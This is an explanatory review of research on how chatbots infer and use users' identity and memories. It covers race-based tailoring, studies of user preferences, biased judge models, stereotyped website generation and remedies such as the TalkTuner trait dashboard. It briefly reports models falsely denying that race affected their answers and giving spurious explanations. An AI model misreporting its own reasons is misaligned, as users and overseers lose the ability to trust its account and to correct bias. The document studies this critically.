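Kantharuban and colleagues argue that users should know when a chatbot has inferred their identity, especially if this affects the answer, and should be able to control how it uses the information. When a chatbot can't tell whether a user wants their race considered, it may stereotype them if it uses race and give them a default answer that doesn't suit them if it doesn't. If it tells the user whether it used race, the user can correct it.

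Disclosure could help even when users have stated their race. In the university recommendations, Asian users who did so heard more about science and engineering programmes, and Black users who did so heard more about agricultural ones. Several historically Black universities have "Agricultural" in their names, which may explain part of this result. Still, a student who writes "keep in mind, I am Black" hasn't expressed an interest in agriculture. A notice that race had affected the list would give the student a reason to ask for a broader one.

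The main objection is that models often misreport their own reasons. Chen and colleagues warn that models' explanations can be convincing but spurious, and Kantharuban and colleagues themselves found cases where models falsely denied that race had mattered. A false denial could be worse than silence, because it may stop the user from looking further. Admissions aren't reliable evidence either. Models nearly always said that race had played a part when Black or Hispanic users stated their race, but they may have been responding to the mention of race in the prompt rather than detecting its effect on the list.

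This is a good objection to relying on the model's own account. But a chatbot service could instead compare answers with and without a stored memory, as the Princeton researchers did, and tell the user if the memory made a clear difference. This would take several times as much computing power, so it might make sense only for important requests. It would also work better for a name or memory, which the service can remove, than for a dialect or topic that runs through the whole conversation.

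### Whether users prefer tailored answers

Even if tailoring is fair, people may not want it. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested this with 87 people, using profiles of their preferences and recent experiences, and questions from their ChatGPT histories. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5 answered each question with and without relevant memories, and participants chose the answer they preferred. The researchers also varied how strongly they encouraged the model to use the memories.

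| Instruction to the model | Preferred answer with memory | Preferred answer without memory | About the same |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Use memories only if they clearly improve the answer | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use memories where relevant | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use memories whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

With the ordinary instruction, in the middle row, people had no clear preference between answers with and without memories. The study has 821 usable judgements in total, and even if all of them had come from this condition, chance could easily produce a gap of 3.2 points. When the researchers told models to use memories whenever possible, the gap was much larger, and people preferred the answers without memories.

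Preferences also differed greatly between models. With the ordinary instruction, people preferred Claude's answers with memory by 48.1% to 36.5%, but preferred Gemini's answers without memory by 59.5% to 30.7%. Users may therefore object less to memory itself than to how a particular model uses it.

The researchers selected questions where memory substantially changed the answer, so the results don't describe an average chat. People's preferences were also unstable. When ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later, they preferred the same answer only 68% of the time.

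Judge models chose the answers with memory substantially more often than the users did, so a developer who relies on such a judge could make a chatbot more personal than its users want. On pairs where people had a strong preference, an ordinary judge model predicted their choice 59.6% of the time. A model trained on other participants' choices was right 72.8% of the time, close to the 73.9% rate at which people repeated their own strong preferences after three days.

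A judge's verdict can also depend on what information it has about the user. *UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026) had seven models answer 1,000 requests from a large Chinese chatbot service, both with and without a short user profile. The profile gave broad categories for traits such as age, education, region and how often the person liked or disliked answers. A judge preferred the untailored answer 62.5% of the time when it couldn't see the profile, and 54.8% of the time when it could.

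Knowing something about users should help a judge recognise what suits them, and in a separate test on real users' choices, access to the profile raised the judge's accuracy from 76.9% to 81.9%. But when the researchers gave the judge a scrambled profile, 43% of its shift towards tailored answers remained, or about 3.3 percentage points. That part of the shift can't come from a good match between the answer and the user.

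Such a judge may also fail to detect bias. If it is told only that a user is an older person from a rural area with little schooling, it may reward an answer that fits a stereotype of such people. Users' own judgements are better evidence of whether tailoring helps, although users can't assess what they don't notice.

### Tailoring that users don't notice

In *Biased or Personalized?*, Entezami and Endres (2026) studied a case where much of the result is hidden. They had GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 build 800 websites, half personal pages and half online shops. The requests differed only in the user's first name and age.

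In a sample of 120 personal pages, all 15 that DeepSeek made for older men listed woodworking as a skill, and all 15 for older women listed knitting or crochet. None of its pages for other groups listed either skill. Both models used pink and purple only for women. The online shops DeepSeek made averaged 5.45 files for men and 4.31 for women.

A name and an age don't show that someone knits, so the invented skills fail the relevance test. Users can easily replace them, though. The number of files has even less to do with gender, and a user without programming experience might never notice it. More files don't necessarily mean better software, so the study shows that the code differed but not that women got worse websites.

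The researchers then watched 20 people build personal pages with their own ChatGPT accounts. Thirteen said that ChatGPT had personalised its work, and all their examples concerned content, such as details from a résumé, rather than design or code. This can't show that they missed any bias, because the researchers had no untailored versions of the pages to compare. But it suggests that asking people whether they like personalisation will mainly reveal what they think of the visible part.

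Participants disagreed about whether ChatGPT's memory was useful. Some liked not having to repeat their background, while others were annoyed when ChatGPT brought up something from an unrelated conversation. Several were happy for it to remember a project but less comfortable with it remembering things about them. One was alarmed that it had saved their date of birth.

### Where a remedy can act

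A developer can intervene at several points between the user's first cue and the finished answer. The table compares the options.

| Where it acts | Example | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the user reveals | Flag personal details so the user can remove them | Topics and writing style still give clues |
| What the system stores | Tag prejudiced memories, or keep each project's memory separate | Doesn't affect guesses made within one conversation |
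| What the model represents | Steer towards the stated identity, or project out a trait | Can change other traits or make the writing worse |
| What the model writes | Choose the least distorted of several drafts | Corrects only what the scoring program measures |
| What the user can see | Show the model's guesses and let the user change them | Users must notice the problem and act |

*Disclose with Care* (2026) describes a remedy at the first of these points, for chatbots that interview people. After the interview, the user can review and edit the whole conversation before submitting it. One version underlines personal details and offers two ways to disguise each one. These edits can keep details out of the stored record, but the chatbot has already used them in its replies. To prevent tailoring, the system would have to flag personal details before the user sends each message.

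Removing details also removes useful tailoring. For example, someone who deletes every mention of pregnancy may get worse medical advice. Separating memory by project is less drastic, because a chatbot could still remember the manager's spreadsheet without bringing his complaints about colleagues into a job advertisement. But separating memory wouldn't help if he made those complaints while working on the advertisement.

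Interventions inside the model can correct a wrong guess about the user without requiring the user to hide anything, but they don't settle whether the user's actual trait should affect the answer. For that, a developer would have to change or check the answer itself.

### A dashboard for the model's guesses

Chen and colleagues combined an intervention inside the model with a display for the user. Their prototype, called TalkTuner, runs on Llama 2 Chat 13B, an early open-weight model, and works as follows:

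1. Linear probes read four traits from the model's activations: age, gender, education and socio-economic status.
2. A panel beside the chat shows the leading guess for each trait and a confidence level from 0 to 100%. Every trait starts as "unknown", and the guesses change during the conversation.
3. The user can set a trait to 100% or 0%. The system then steers the model's activations accordingly and writes a new answer.

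The researchers trained one set of probes to read the traits and another to change them. They trained the second set on activations at the end of ordinary requests, rather than after an added sentence about the user. On 30 questions for each trait, GPT-4 identified the group the model had been steered towards 93% to 100% of the time when the second set was used, and 80% to 93% of the time when the reading probes were used.

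Nineteen people, mostly students and researchers, used the prototype to plan a party outfit, a trip and an exercise programme. After six turns, its guesses about their age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. Over whole conversations, accuracy was 70.4% for men and 58.6% for women, so women had more wrong guesses to correct.

The controls also helped participants find possible bias. One participant had asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives, and got an eight-day plan after he changed his socio-economic status to "low". Three people got more detailed answers when they set their gender to male. In the researchers' own tests, the model's first answer included direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but after the researchers set the user's status to low, its answer was that there were no direct flights.

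These examples show what the model can do with a trait, which may differ from what it normally does. Setting a trait to 100% may push the activations much further than an ordinary guess would. Participants also compared individual answers, so some of the differences they noticed could be due to chance.

Participants generally wanted the dashboard, rating their wish to see the model's guesses at 6.1 out of 7 and their wish to use the controls at 6.0. Ten linked their trust in the chatbot to how accurate its guesses were, though finding stereotyped answers often reduced that trust. Five found it uncomfortable to see the guesses. One participant said that a poor person might not enjoy marking their own status as "low".

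Another participant, a man, kept getting suggestions for dresses because the model took him for a woman. He would have welcomed conventional men's clothes, so removing all gendered advice wouldn't have given him what he wanted. Chen and colleagues conclude that giving such users control may serve them better than automatically eliminating every bias.

But user control can also leave the people a model treats badly to correct the problem themselves. One woman found that she got better answers as a "male" user, and was sad that the best setting didn't match who she was. If many women find the same, the developer should fix the answers instead of expecting each woman to change a setting.

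A display may also have little effect on what people do. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), people designed their own chatbots, and some saw a picture of the chatbot's internal traits. Those who saw it tried an average of 1.64 different prompts, compared with 1.58 for those who didn't, which was not a significant difference. The picture showed the chatbot's traits rather than its guesses about the user, and people might react more strongly to a wrong guess about themselves.

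*Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) proposes a more detailed tool, Latent Mirror, that would also show the evidence behind a guess. For example, it might tell a user that the model seems to assume they have a chronic illness, and display the old message in which they mentioned a symptom. The user could then correct the assumption. This would be more useful than a bare percentage because people could see why the model was wrong. But the service would have to put the guess into words to display it, which could create a health record that didn't exist before.
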